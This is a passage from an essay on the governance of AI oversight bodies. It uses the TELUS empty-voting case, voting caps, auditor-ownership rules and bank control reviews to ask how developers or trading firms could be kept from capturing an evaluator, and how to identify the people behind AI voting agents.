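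The British Columbia Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 12 October 2012. It agreed that Mason's small stake was concerning but held that courts could intervene only where a statute allowed it. It said any remedy "must lie in legislative and regulatory change". In *Corporate Voting*, Edelman and Thompson (2009) had instead urged courts to revive traditional limits on vote buying to deal with empty voters.

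Five days after the ruling, 62.9 per cent of the voting shares backed the board's plan. If Mason voted all its shares against, support among the other voters was at least 78 per cent. The plan needed only a simple majority. An earlier version had needed two-thirds, and TELUS had withdrawn it after Mason opposed it.

Tingle doubts that this was empty voting. Mason had a large stake in the outcome of the vote, and its interest looked much like that of other holders of voting shares, who would also lose their premium. Even a judge who knew every detail of Mason's trades would have had to decide whether the vote was meant to serve TELUS as a whole or the holders of its voting shares.

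### When a financial stake is the wrong qualification

Even loyal shareholders may have a reason to weaken an AI oversight body. Suppose dropping its strictest test would make Lantern $5 million more valuable, because developers would send it more business, but would expose the public to an expected $200 million of harm. Every shareholder with a positive economic interest would gain from dropping the test, and the largest would gain most. A short-seller would want to keep the test, but Hu and Black's rule would bar them from voting. Ribstein's investor with shares on both sides would have even more reason to drop the test, since the developers would probably gain too.

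Lantern could not give votes to the people the test protects, because nobody can list them all in advance. Anthropic deals with this problem by letting trustees with no financial interest choose most of its directors. Another approach is to give different groups a fixed share of the power. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits organisations that write standards, traditionally expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that deals with safety.

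In Sweden's 34-member group on Microsoft's file format, a one-third limit would have capped Microsoft's partners at 11 votes, too few to win alone. But it would have worked only if the Swedish institute had put them all in the same category. Many could have described themselves as independent users of office software, and for some that would have been a fair description.

### Keeping the overseen from controlling the overseer

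People may find it easier to agree on who should not have power over an overseer than on who deserves it. Stock exchanges, audit firms and banks all have rules about who may not hold such power.

Stock exchanges supervise the brokers that trade on them, so they have reason to prevent a broker from taking control. Under Nasdaq's charter, any votes that one holder casts above 5 per cent of the total do not count. The board can grant exceptions, but not to brokers.

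A 5 per cent cap would not have saved Lantern's test. The trading firm would have lost 10,000 of its 60,000 votes and still won by 330,000 to 320,000. A 4 per cent cap would have produced a tie and defeated the proposal. An institution that expects close votes therefore needs a cap below its usual margin of victory. It must also stop two borrowers from getting around the cap by taking 30,000 shares each.

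Audit firms, like model evaluators, are paid by the companies they check. EU law requires qualified auditors or audit firms to hold a majority of the votes in an audit firm, and American states generally have a similar rule for accountants. A hedge fund therefore could not take control by borrowing shares, and a qualified owner who misused their votes could lose the right to practise.

Some private equity investors profit from accounting firms despite this rule. They buy the tax and consulting business and leave the audit work in a separate firm that accountants own, although that firm may depend on the investors' company for staff and services. AI evaluation has no licensed profession yet, so an evaluator that copied the rule would first have to decide who counts as qualified.

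The rules for banks are stricter, and a buyer needs clearance before it acquires control. In the United States, a buyer generally has to give a federal regulator 60 days' notice, and regulators often presume control at 10 per cent of the voting shares. EU supervisors review purchases of 10 per cent or more, checking the buyer's reputation and the source of its money.

A 60-day review would stop a buyer who relied on a five-day loan, but the trading firm at Lantern needed only 6 per cent, too little to trigger one. An AI oversight body would need a much lower threshold, perhaps 2 per cent, that counted votes a person had borrowed or could direct as well as shares the person owned. Honest investors would face delays. Whoever ran the reviews would also gain power over the overseer, and a government that disliked strict testing could approve only buyers who also disliked it.

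### Finding the person behind an agent

All these rules depend on knowing who controls a vote. A voting cap works only if the institution can tell that twenty accounts belong to one person. Company records may not help, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new requirement to report their owners to the government.

A professional licence gives the institution a named human to question and punish. An AI agent can't hold a licence, but a licensed owner might still vote as an agent advised, and the institution couldn't tell this from the licence.

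Prior approval is better suited to the problem because the applicant has to prove who is in charge. If a company run by software cannot name anybody, the reviewer can refuse. An oversight body could ask large voters who can change the agent's instructions, who can switch it off and whose money it uses. These might be three different people. Somebody could also pay a stranger to sign the form, so the penalty for a false answer would need to be large enough to deter the stranger.

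AI delegates raise a different problem, because their users may all be real, honest and easy to identify. In the earlier hypothetical, one AI system directed 20 million votes for its users, and the proposal passed by 47 million to 33 million. If the company capped the votes that any one person or system could direct at 5 per cent, only 5 million of the AI system's votes would count, and the proposal would fail by 33 million to 32 million.

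The users would lose three-quarters of their votes because they chose a popular adviser. The adviser's maker could also avoid the cap by selling the same system under four names, so the company would have to ask which model each delegate runs on.
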